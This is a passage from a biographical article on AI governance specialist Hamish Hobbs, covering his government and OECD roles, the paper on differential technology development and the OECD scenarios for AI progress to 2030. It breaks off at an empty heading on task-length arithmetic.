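# Hamish Hobbs: career and work on AI governance

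## Education, government posts and research affiliations

Hamish Hobbs is a specialist in AI governance, the laws, standards and institutions through which governments and companies control artificial intelligence. He is Director of AI Policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank on extreme risks, including those from AI and biotechnology. Earlier he advised the Australian and British governments, held a research post at Oxford University and worked at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member states and sets standards. His two main publications, both co-written, are a paper on steering the order in which technologies arrive, which grew out of his time at Oxford, and a 2026 OECD paper on how AI might develop by 2030.

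Most public information about his career comes from short biographies published online by employers and conference organisers. They list the same posts but give hardly any dates. The evidence for his present title is the *Team* page of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation of which he is an affiliate. The page still listed him as CLTR's Director of AI Policy on 26 November 2026.

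### Education and government posts

Hobbs has a BSc in geography and a BA in politics and international relations from the University of Western Australia, according to *Hamish Hobbs*, a 2023 OECD speaker biography. His graduation years are not public. The Org, a website that compiles business profiles, has two entries for him, both also titled *Hamish Hobbs*. One lists degrees in political science, international relations and geography. The other lists a BA and a BSc, as well as academic programmes at Lund University in Sweden and at universities in California, but gives no qualifications for those programmes. The OECD's account is safer to rely on because he worked there and because The Org makes a clear mistake elsewhere about his time at Oxford.

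In Australia, Hobbs worked at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across government. His profile on the OECD's AI policy website describes him as "an advisor to the Prime Minister of Australia", while The Org lists him only as "Adviser at the Department". No dates for the job are public, so it is unclear which prime minister he served.

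He also worked for the UK government's Office for AI, the unit then responsible for national AI policy, where The Org lists his title as International Policy Adviser. This post has no public dates either, and it is unclear where it falls in the order of his jobs. The OECD profile puts Oxford before his next employer and mentions both government jobs only as previous work. The Org lists the Office for AI, then Oxford, then the Australian department. Such lists usually start with the most recent job, so Hobbs may have gone from the Australian department to Oxford and then to the Office for AI, perhaps with some overlap.

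### Research Scholar at Oxford

Hobbs was a Research Scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University institute that studied long-term risks from 2005 to 2024. According to his OECD profile, he "researched the governance of emerging technologies and long-term risks" there. The dates of this role are also missing, but his biographies place it before his work advising the OECD. If The Org is right that the OECD work began in November 2021, he must have started at FHI before then.

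The Org wrongly credits Hobbs with a "Research Scholar degree" from Oxford. Research Scholar was a job in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*. The institute described the programme as "somewhere between a research degree, a residency, and a research fellowship", but scholars had a two-year contract and a salary that depended on experience, and they received no qualification. Hobbs held the lower of two grades, which required no significant research record, and many scholars at that grade had only a first degree. Senior Research Scholars had a doctorate, or a master's degree and further research experience. The institute preferred applicants from technical subjects such as mathematics or economics, though it told social scientists that they might also be a good fit.

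Scholars largely chose their own work. They could join up to four supervised six-week projects a year, and in the second year they took on a project of three to six months that was meant to produce something tangible. Each scholar met an adviser every fortnight. The programme's unifying theme was what FHI called macrostrategy, which meant working out which present actions matter most for the very long-term future. The institute did not expect everyone to stay in research. It considered advising governments legitimate work for scholars, and members of the programme advised the Czech and British governments on COVID-19 and the Mexican government on its national AI strategy. Hobbs was moving between policy jobs, and the post took him less far from policy work than an academic fellowship would have.

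GovAI, which lists Hobbs, is an independent non-profit in the United States with a British subsidiary. It is separate from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, although the two have several people in common. Robert Trager leads GovAI's work on international governance and co-directs the Initiative, and Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, is a visiting fellow at the Initiative. The Initiative's people page did not include Hobbs in April 2026. That page would not show an outside co-author, so he may still have collaborated with the Initiative, but the only Oxford position in any of his biographies is at FHI.

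### A Longview adviser inside the OECD

Hobbs next worked for Longview Philanthropy, an organisation that advises donors and makes grants. Longview's staff profile, *Hamish Hobbs*, describes him as "embedded" in the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, where he led a project on how the OECD could better help its member and partner states manage long-term, extreme risks. Officials use strategic foresight, the structured study of several plausible futures, to test policies rather than to predict what will happen. The Org, the only source for when this work began, dates his role as an adviser to the OECD from November 2021 and a consultancy on emerging global risks from January 2022.

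Hobbs advised the OECD, an intergovernmental body, while employed by Longview Philanthropy, a private organisation. The OECD disclosed this more clearly in some places than in others. Its AI website listed Longview as his affiliation and classed him under "Business". The OECD's *AI Foresight* (2023), a summary of a conference session held in March 2023, called him "Policy Advisor at Longview Philanthropy and to the OECD Strategic Foresight Unit". By September 2023, the OECD's record of an expert meeting listed him only as a member of the unit, presenting for the secretariat. There is no sign that Longview shaped the content of his work, but it had its own interest in the subject of his project and has an AI programme.

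His brief widened over time. According to the OECD's biographies, he advised across its directorates on AI, biotechnology, technology governance and international cooperation between regulators. In a later profile, online in February 2025, GovAI said he worked in the Office of the Secretary-General, the OECD's head, and led the Horizontal Initiative on Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Transformations. "Horizontal" is the OECD's word for work that cuts across its departments. GovAI did not mention Longview, and it is not public whether the OECD had hired him directly by then or Longview still paid him.

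Few remarks from these years are attributed to him alone. At the March 2023 conference, which dealt with AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills, he sat on a panel about the future course of AI with speakers from DeepMind, the World Privacy Forum, a Slovenian research institute and the German labour ministry. According to the OECD's summary of the session, he and Nicklas Lundblad of DeepMind argued that policymakers needed new frameworks to limit the risks of deploying AI systems that act with more autonomy. The point arose in discussion of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems act in line with people's goals and preferences. The summary also records that Hobbs saw a prominent role for a new OECD expert group in giving governments guidelines and evidence on responsible AI.

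### The Expert Group on AI Futures

The new group, the Expert Group on AI Futures, first met on 13 July 2023. The Strategic Foresight Unit convened it with the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, the organisation's centre for AI policy. It initially had 54 experts from at least 21 countries, about a third of them women, drawn from government, business, universities and civil society (OECD, 2023). Its chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. Hobbs was a member of the group, according to his OECD profile, and also worked for the secretariat that ran it.

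Its first large task was a survey of its own members. According to OECD (2024), a summary of the group's two-day second meeting in September 2023, the secretariat and members compiled 131 items: 43 possible risks of AI, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. Members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and again for actionability. Importance meant how much governments should focus on the item, given the size and probability of its possible effects. Actionability meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve on it over the next 10 to 20 years if they had the political will, so a high score was not a forecast that governments would act. The secretariat also calculated how widely the scores for each item varied, because an average of 5 can mean that most members gave middling scores or that they were split between high and low ones.

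Hobbs used the results to sketch a desirable and an undesirable future. He took the top fifth of items by importance and kept those in the upper half of the scale for actionability. In the desirable future, governments control the training and release of high-risk models, good technical safety tools exist, countries cooperate, many people share the benefits, and a well-informed public and strong democratic institutions provide oversight. The undesirable future is mostly the reverse, but it also includes frequent misuse of AI by malicious actors and competition between countries that lowers safety and ethical standards. Hobbs told the group that these sketches would become full scenarios for a meeting in November, where members would look for policies that lead towards the desirable future and away from the undesirable one.

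The second step of the selection would drop any danger that the experts thought grave but hard to do anything about, even though such a danger might deserve the most thought. Members raised a related worry at the meeting, when they asked the OECD to make clear that low actionability did not mean low priority. Some also suspected that people rate what they already know highly, which might explain why risks were rated somewhat more important than benefits. Others pointed out that the survey asked about the effects of AI and hardly about its speed, though societies have more room to respond to gradual change than to abrupt change.

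The members agreed on more than one might expect from such a mixed group. They wanted to control dangerous models and prevent concentrations of power, and they seemed to agree that a complete ban on advanced AI would do harm while more controlled release might help. They disagreed over whether nuclear weapons treaties are a useful model for AI. One expert thought the comparison misleading because the harms of AI are invisible; others replied that radiation is invisible too. They also disagreed on whether governments should build up AI-specific regulatory powers or rely more on broader laws such as data protection.

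The group's main product was a 2024 report, *Assessing potential future AI risks, benefits and policy imperatives*. By June, when a draft was circulating, the group had listed 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and the report narrowed each list to ten. It concluded overall, as the OECD put it in *AI's potential futures*, that AI could bring large and even revolutionary benefits, but that its risks could grow significantly unless governments deliberately intervened. The group also urged governments to invest more in foresight, since some trends may be difficult or impossible to reverse later.

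The first two of the ten benefits are faster scientific discovery and faster economic growth. Growth estimates ranged from a 1 to 7% rise in world output by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over decades, which would happen only if developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. The other benefits are less poverty and inequality, progress on global problems such as climate change, better decisions and forecasts, better information, better health care and education, better jobs, stronger civil society, and more transparent public institutions.

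Several of the ten risks are the reverse of possible benefits. AI could widen inequality as well as reduce it, and could spread manipulation and disinformation as well as improve public information. The group was also concerned about cyberattacks, invasive surveillance, accidents in critical systems such as power and finance, and systems too opaque for anyone to hold their makers to account. The remaining risks, which relate more to control, are AI whose objectives do not match human intentions, races in which companies or countries put speed before safety, excessive concentration of power, and governments that cannot keep up with AI.

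The group's policy priorities included clear rules on who is liable when AI causes harm, bans on certain "red line" uses, mandatory disclosure of how developers build and test their models, and risk management throughout a system's life. It also called for international standards to slow competitive races, more money for safety research, retraining for workers, support for civil society, measures against concentrated power, and policies aimed at particular benefits, such as those in health care. These are the group's joint findings. Hobbs's work on the scenarios helped inform them, but no public source shows how much of the report he wrote or which of its priorities he would put first.

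At a meeting in June 2024, which the OECD also summarised, some members wanted a separate strand of work on AGI and asked what governments would do if it arrived by 2027 or sooner. Others replied that AGI already received too much attention and that large technology companies often promoted the subject to attract funding. One member suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few AI abilities advance dramatically but old weaknesses, such as false statements by language models, remain.

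### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Hobbs appears to have moved to CLTR in 2025. GovAI's profile of him still placed him at the OECD on 17 November 2025, but by 29 November its people page listed him as CLTR's Director of AI Policy. Organisations often update such pages late and one at a time, so he could have changed jobs months earlier. The OECD's own profile still described him as a Longview adviser in January 2026, probably because nobody had revised it. The OECD paper on AI by 2030 therefore appeared after he had taken up his new title.

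CLTR described itself as an independent think tank with a mission "to transform global resilience to extreme risks" in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for British policymakers that it wrote with CETaS before Hobbs joined. Its first Head of AI Policy was Jess Whittlestone, a researcher from Cambridge, whose appointment it announced in *Dr Jess Whittlestone appointed Head of AI Policy*. GovAI now lists her as a Senior Adviser at CLTR. Hobbs may have taken over her responsibilities, but their titles differ and the post of director could be new.

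On 25 September 2025, CLTR published a report on how well Britain is prepared for AI emergencies, such as disruption to critical infrastructure or misuse by malicious actors. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, Tom Whittaker quoted the report's finding that the British government lacks "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", and noted its criticism that current safeguards depend heavily on voluntary commitments by AI companies. Nothing connects Hobbs personally with the report, and he may not yet have joined CLTR when it came out. No CLTR publication, parliamentary evidence or press comment under his own name has come to light to show what he has argued for in the job.

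## The paper on steering the order in which technologies arrive

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues based *Differential technology development* (2022) on the claims that the order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do, and that people can sometimes change that order. They posted the paper online in October 2022 and revised it in December 2023. The journal *Science and Public Policy* published it in July 2024 under a new title, *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

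Hobbs is the second of five authors. Jonas Sandbrink, the first, was then a doctoral researcher in medicine at Oxford and was also affiliated with FHI. His 2023 thesis was on preventing deliberate pandemics. Jacob Swett worked at altLabs, a company in Berkeley, California. Allan Dafoe gave GovAI as his affiliation. Anders Sandberg was a researcher at FHI and the Oxford Martin School. In announcing the paper on the EA Forum, a discussion site, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues said that Hobbs had done most of his work on it while FHI funded him as a Research Scholar.

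Sandberg also wrote his own chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, which draws partly on the joint paper. In it he discusses many historical cases, and the judgements about them are his alone.

### Bostrom's idea and what the authors added

The idea comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traced the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential will probably be breached. A breach is tolerable for some technologies, but a single one could be fatal for others, such as destructive nanobots that copy themselves in the wild. He thought people could affect the speed of development and perhaps its sequence, so he proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by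 other technologies". For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanobots should come before many countries can build nanobots.

Sandbrink and colleagues took the concept from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014), which applied it to advanced AI. They wrote that people had already discussed it widely, but only within a limited community, and they believed theirs was the first academic article to set it out comprehensively. They addressed the article to people who work on responsible innovation, a field of research and policy on anticipating and shaping the social effects of new technology. That field had mostly tried to improve one technology at a time, while they looked at a whole portfolio of technologies, some of which reduce the risks of others.

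They took climate policy as their model. Governments have regulated fossil fuels, but they have also paid to bring forward solar and wind power, which compete with them. The authors asked whether the same approach could work for other risks, and under what conditions. Their concept was therefore broader than that of Bostrom, whose main concern was human extinction, and more cautious, since they treated feasibility as an open question.

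### The four categories

The authors sort technologies by how they affect a risk. A *risk-increasing technology* harms society, gradually and insidiously or by making a catastrophe possible. A *safety technology* reduces the harm by modifying the risky technology. A *defensive technology* reduces the risk without modifying the risky technology. A *substitute technology* provides similar benefits with less risk.

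Coal power illustrates all four types of technology. A coal-fired power station is the risk-increasing technology, because its emissions warm the climate. Carbon capture, which Sandberg gives as an example of a safety technology, alters the station so that it emits less. A sea wall would count as defensive, since it protects a town from rising water without changing the station. Solar panels are a substitute for the station.

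The categories differ in whose cooperation they need. Safety technology usually depends on the people who make or use the dangerous technology, and they may not want it. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. Military resentment delayed it for years, and some officers may have deliberately set the codes to zeros. A town can build a defence such as a sea wall without the power company's cooperation. A substitute needs customers, so it usually has to become cheap.

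Some cases are borderline. Sandberg classes seat belts and airbags as defensive because they don't change the car's basic technology, but they could equally be safety technologies because manufacturers build them into the car.

### Foreseeing effects and changing timing

The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are "sometimes viable". However, the two rarely coincide. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the best-known account of this problem, by the British historian of science David Collingridge. He argued that the conditions that let a society understand a technology conflict with those that let it control the technology. Early on, people can still redirect a technology but do not know its effects. By the time they do, companies and users depend on it.

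People have often failed to foresee how a technology would be used. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, predicted that it would make war impossible. Soviet censors in the 1960s saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg nevertheless argues that anticipating risks is easier in some circumstances. Sometimes the risk follows from a technology's defining feature. Physicists knew that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so they could tell in advance that a nuclear bomb would be more destructive. Sometimes a technology improves in small steps, and people can anticipate the risks of later models from earlier ones. When a technology spreads slowly, people also have time to observe the damage and respond, as they did with car safety.

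Newer evidence supports part of this. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026) covers 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and finds that their adoption follows very similar S-shaped curves. Its forecasts for decades ahead are typically right to within a factor of two, even when a technology has reached only 5% of its eventual spread. But they don't predict what harm people will do with the technology, and at 5% the easiest moment to intervene may already have passed.

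Solar power is the best case for accelerating a technology. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. Early government support paid for the first, expensive doublings. Large budgets probably brought the atomic bomb and the Moon landing forward by a decade or more each, but Sandberg thinks they are poor models because both were products of superpower rivalry.

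Slowing a technology is harder. Sandberg reviewed past bans and concludes that they can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are high, or when many parties are involved. States have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling materials and key components. The US government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code. A United Nations protocol banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. Bans on human cloning have held largely because hardly anyone wants it. AI has features from both lists. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres, but demand for AI is also enormous, and a finished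 model is a file that people can copy.

In section 5.3.1 of the 2023 revision, the authors concede that delaying a technology may be difficult unless one actor, or a handful of coordinating actors, leads the field. For technologies that affect global power, they suggest that "coordination through international organisations may have the greatest leverage". Hobbs was already advising one such organisation, the OECD, when the paper's first version appeared. This account of the section relies on a reader's quotation in *Thinking Out Loud*, a post on the Summer of Protocols forum.

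Whoever has the most leverage may still have little. Chatham House (2026), a British foreign-affairs institute, judged that the current political economy of AI makes binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of it "close to impossible", and that progress may have to wait until the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. In the strategic model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if two states are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up. If they are very hostile and close in capability, the one that is behind cuts corners to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A delay that holds back only the leader could therefore raise or lower the danger, depending on how hostile the rivals are.

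### What funders, governments and companies could do

The authors suggest that governments can change their research priorities and regulate technologies, philanthropic funders can choose which research and development to support, and companies can include the approach in their social responsibility policies. Sandbrink proposed a more specific tool in his thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management* (Sandbrink, 2023). "Dual-use" research can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. He suggested that when two projects are close to being funded, the funder should use the risk of misuse as a tiebreaker, with a tiered score for each project. This would give scientists a reason to propose safer work.

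Sandberg puts more weight on speeding up protective technology than on slowing dangerous technology. Speeding up research wins support more easily, because researchers fight cuts to their field and welcome new money. It also needs less agreement, since a protective technology needs only one willing funder, while stopping a dangerous one requires every capable group to hold back. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge the risk and go ahead.

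Markets already supply some of this protection. Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed in the first year, sales never fully recovered, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Customers could see the danger and bore it themselves. When harm is slow or hard to measure, or falls on other people, companies have much less reason to prevent it, so public and charitable money can make more difference.

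### Synthetic biology and AI

In the first two versions the authors called their approach "particularly promising" for synthetic biology and AI. Sandberg's chapter gives examples. Some laboratories make pathogens more transmissible to study them. Funders could speed up work on vaccines against the whole class of pathogens under study, or researchers could build weak points into the modified organisms. Companies that make DNA to order could improve their screening to catch dangerous sequences that are not on a list of known pathogens. Scientists have also proposed vaccines that spread by themselves through wild animals, and a substitute that did not rely on a virus for delivery could achieve the same end with less risk.

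Sandberg wants methods for making AI safe to arrive before very powerful AI does. He thinks it is more feasible to give a system good motivations than to confine one with bad motivations. He also reports an argument for moving fairly quickly. A safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might reduce the risks from biotechnology and nanotechnology, so delaying it could leave people exposed to those risks for longer. Bostrom made much the same argument in 2002, when he listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting. People who accept this argument and people who reject it could recommend opposite speeds for AI while both claiming to follow the same principle.

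### How the claims changed between versions

The authors considered other names from the start, including "responsible innovation sequencing" and "differential progress". They chose a different name for the journal version, and the abstracts of the three versions show other changes as well.

| | October 2022 | December 2023 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or description | A "responsible innovation principle" | An "innovation governance consideration" | "Risk-sensitive innovation" |
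| Dangerous technologies | Delay | Delay or halt | Delay or halt |
| Use late in a harmful technology's spread | May still be useful | No claim | No claim |
| Synthetic biology and AI | "Particularly promising" for potential catastrophic risks | "Particularly promising" for potential risks | Can address risks |
| Place in wider governance | A principle that calls for action | One lens, "not a substitute" for broader governance | No statement |

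Most of the changes make the paper more modest. The October 2022 text of *Differential technology development* opens by criticising responsible innovation for its focus on individual technologies, then offers a principle that tells people what to do. By December 2023, the paper instead offered a way to generate options, which officials would then weigh against their other priorities. The authors also removed the claim about technologies already in wide use, at least from the abstract. That was one of the more useful claims because it offered a partial way out of Collingridge's dilemma. If a good substitute can still help once the damage is visible, foresight matters less.

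By contrast, the first abstract mentioned only delaying dangerous technologies, while the later two also mention halting them. The final abstract also omits the sentence about wider governance, but keeps the wording that both conditions are only sometimes met.

### Objections and replies

Bostrom himself conjectured that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some technology could provide. This seems to undermine the whole approach, because delaying a technology would then be pointless. Sandberg replies that the order still matters even if the full list of inventions does not change. He argues that if people had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, they could have prevented the pandemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

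Delaying a technology helps only if people use the extra time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) includes a model in which researchers and governments can make a harmful technology safe by working on it, but its harms are harder to fix once it is widely used. Expanding its use slowly therefore lets society learn whether the technology is dangerous and gives it longer to make the technology safe.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a different model, which gives a reason to speed up science. Large organisations provide the defence, small ones are the threat, and small ones get each new capability T years later. If science grows at a rate g, and s and o measure how readily it produces safe and offensive capabilities, the ratio of safe to offensive capabilities is (s/o)(1 + g)^T. Faster growth raises the ratio because it widens the defenders' lead. With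 a ten-year lag, growth of 4% a year instead of 2% raises it by about a fifth. This advantage shrinks if AI gives small groups earlier access to new capabilities, and disappears if they get them all immediately. The model is a good argument against slowing science in general, but Sandbrink and colleagues propose only to change the mix of technologies, which in this model means raising s relative to o.

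Nielsen raises a more fundamental objection. He doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies are protective. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack threatens mass killing, but its purpose is to prevent war. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI or let companies control their users. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Geoengineering, large-scale intervention in the climate, may limit warming or disrupt the Indian monsoon. Nielsen adds that some work on AI safety has plausibly sped up AI development.

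The later versions of the paper partly address Nielsen's objection by referring to technologies that reduce a *specific* risk, so the same technology can protect against one danger and be harmful in another respect. A missile shield reduces the damage from an incoming missile but may raise the chance that someone launches one. Naming the risk makes the label clearer, but deciding whether to build the shield still requires the wider assessment that the authors called for in 2023. Nielsen recommends regular reassessment by independent evaluators from different backgrounds. He accepts that the category is often clear for existing technologies, such as better aircraft safety engineering, but finds it much less clear for long-run bets on new ones, which are the cases it was meant for.

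Safety improvements can also lead people to take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. A simple model shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose a company chooses how capable a system to release, C, and the chance that it causes no disaster is e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work that others have done. If the company values a safe system at C and a disaster at zero, it does best by setting C equal to S. The chance of avoiding disaster is then about 37% however much safety work others do, because the company increases capability in proportion to safety work.

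That result depends on the company always wanting more capability. Airline passengers gain little from a plane that flies as recklessly as possible, which helps explain why flying became much safer once it was popular. The danger is greater when an actor gains a lot from each further step and other people bear part of the risk. The forum reader who quoted section 5.3.1 gave the everyday examples of large cars, which shift danger onto smaller ones, and flood barriers, which increase erosion next door. A country with strong defences might likewise develop dangerous technologies more aggressively. Defensive technology is safer in this respect when it also reaches the people who would otherwise bear the risk.

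### Use since publication

The paper's clearest use has been in teaching. The course *Biosecurity Fundamentals: Pandemics* includes *Differential Technology Development* among its readings, and has a pre-class exercise in which students apply the framing to biosecurity risks from AI and biotechnology. The course also published a 16-minute recording of the paper on 2 January 2025. The recording used the title of the 2023 revision, although the journal version had come out five months earlier.

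The online essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* cites the paper, alongside Nielsen's criticism, as background to its own account of what makes a technology defensive. Richard Moulange, a senior AI policy manager at CLTR, where Hobbs now works, argued in an interview with Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI is crossing critical thresholds in biology while too little money goes into defensive technologies.

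## The OECD paper on how AI might develop by 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four possible scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates by 2030. Hobbs and colleagues consider all four plausible. The resulting systems range from ones much like those of 2025 to ones that match or exceed people at nearly every mental task.

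The OECD published the paper in February 2026 as number 55 in its series of AI papers. According to the acknowledgements, Hobbs drafted it as a member of the Strategic Foresight Unit, working closely with Dexter Docherty of the same unit and with Luis Aranda, Kasumi Sugimoto and Karine Perset of the OECD's division on AI. Rafał Kierzenkowski, the OECD's Senior Counsellor for Strategic Foresight, helped set its direction. It is a working paper that gives its authors' views and, according to a notice at the front, should not be reported as the official position of the OECD or its member countries. Nine national delegations, including those of Britain, Brazil and India, commented on it, but this does not mean they endorsed it.

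### How the authors built the scenarios

The OECD paper draws on a review of research, interviews with experts, foresight methods and projections of past trends, using information available up to October 2025. It starts with what AI could already do. In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In a test of clearly specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, expert graders rated the best system's work as equal to or better than a human's 47.6% of the time. AI was still weaker at learning after release, monitoring its own reasoning, solving unfamiliar problems, creative work, physical tasks and social interaction. The paper also warns that most tests use short tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that developers may train their systems to do well on a particular test.

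They then interviewed nine specialists in computer science or robotics from four continents, including Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Jonas Sandbrink. Sandbrink, the lead author of the paper on the order of technologies, had since moved to the UK's AI Security Institute. The authors asked what the best systems would reliably do in 2030, what they would still fail at and how much human help they would need. The Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the resulting scenarios. The authors say investment, regulation and public opinion could influence progress, but the interviews are weaker evidence on those subjects because the authors chose the interviewees for their technical knowledge.

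Scale has been the most important factor in AI progress. Since 2010 developers have more than quadrupled the computing power used to train leading models each year. The paper cites an estimate that this growth can continue until 2030, which would allow a training run with 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Such a run might draw 6 gigawatts of electricity, while the whole United States uses 477 gigawatts on average. Power supply would begin to limit growth at about that point. Money could run out sooner, because the computing cost of training a leading model rose 2.8-fold a year between 2015 and 2024.

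Since 2024 developers have also trained models to reason step by step, rewarding them for solving problems with checkable answers. This works well for mathematics and programming, but the authors were unsure how far the gains would carry over to other work. Better algorithms also halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

AI could also speed up its own development, though the evidence conflicted. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks. In a different trial, AI slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although they believed it had made them faster.

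### The AI Capability Indicators

The authors compared the scenarios by rating each one on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which cover nine human abilities on scales from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI reproduces every aspect of the human ability. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts relied on judgement where good tests did not exist, as was often the case for creativity and social interaction.

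The scale for problem solving depends on how much of the problem someone has already set out for the machine. Hospital staffing can illustrate the OECD's level descriptions:

- **Level 1:** AI fills a rota from a complete list of staff, shifts and rules.
- **Level 2:** It works with a specialist's model of the hospital and predicts how staffing and waiting times will change over a winter.
- **Level 3:** A manager describes the shortage in ordinary language, and AI turns the description into a problem it can solve.
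- **Level 4:** AI notices from the way staff deal with one another that the rota is causing trouble, and works out what to do.
- **Level 5:** It handles a tangle of medical, legal and personal problems that affect one another and that nobody has defined in advance.

Each rating reflects the best AI of any kind. To reach a level, a system must "consistently and reliably" show most of what that level describes, according to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*. In November 2024, problem solving was rated level 2 because of programs that follow explicit logical rules, for instance to plan deliveries. Chatbots could already accept problems written in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but the experts thought them too unreliable for that level because they made up facts.

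The levels mark differences in kind, so a rise of two levels is not necessarily twice as large as a rise of one. Hobbs and colleagues also described a stall as a plateau at 2025 abilities but gave it the baseline ratings from November 2024. They therefore assumed that a year of rapid progress in reasoning models had not raised any ability by a full level. The OECD planned its first update of the ratings for early 2026. It has since mapped the indicators to occupations, in *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026), to show which are most exposed to AI.

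### The four scenarios

The table gives the ratings for each scenario. Its last row shows the length of the software tasks that AI completes at least half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take.

| Ability | November 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
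| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Software task length | 2.3 hours (2025) | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |

In *Progress Stalls*, larger models and more training in reasoning stop producing gains, or investment collapses. Companies keep finding uses for existing AI, but the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They do short, clearly specified tasks, need detailed instructions and checking, and still make up facts. Problem solving stays at level 2. The authors compare this plateau to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. They thought some further advances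 in algorithms were likely, which counts against this scenario.

In *Progress Slows*, existing methods still bring improvements, but smaller ones, and investors become less willing to pay for them. The historical parallel is antibiotics, where discoveries became rarer after the 1960s. By 2030 AI is a useful assistant that can do computer tasks lasting hours or days, though people still define the tasks and review important decisions. It remembers key facts but struggles to learn new skills after release. Problem solving reaches level 3, even though AI in this scenario reasons like a researcher in mathematics and science, because the higher levels depend on common sense and on understanding people.

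*Progress Continues* assumes that computing power, data and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, much as computer chips did for five decades under Moore's law. AI can then complete many entirely digital professional projects that would take a person about a month. People set the goals and limits. Frequent retraining and large stores of notes let AI learn on the job to some extent. Robots can do some complex work outside factories and warehouses. Problem solving is at level 4, meaning AI can recognise for itself what needs solving.

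In *Progress Accelerates*, AI matches or exceeds people at most or all mental tasks. It pursues broad goals, revises them when circumstances change and learns continually, so its problem solving reaches level 5. Robots still mostly lag behind people. This progress comes from a combination of growing scale, new breakthroughs and AI's own contribution to research. The parallel is DNA sequencing, which became cheaper at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020. Shortages of energy or computing power could prevent the acceleration, as could a lack of new ideas once researchers have found the easy ones.

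The main scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates, so the paper adds two variants of each. In one version of the stall, AI gets better at mathematics and programming but at little else, which raises problem solving to 3. In a "forgetful" version of continued progress, poor memory limits problem solving to 3. The variants of the fastest scenario are AGI, which scores 5 on every scale, and superintelligence, which exceeds the top of most of them.

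### The arithmetic behind the task lengths

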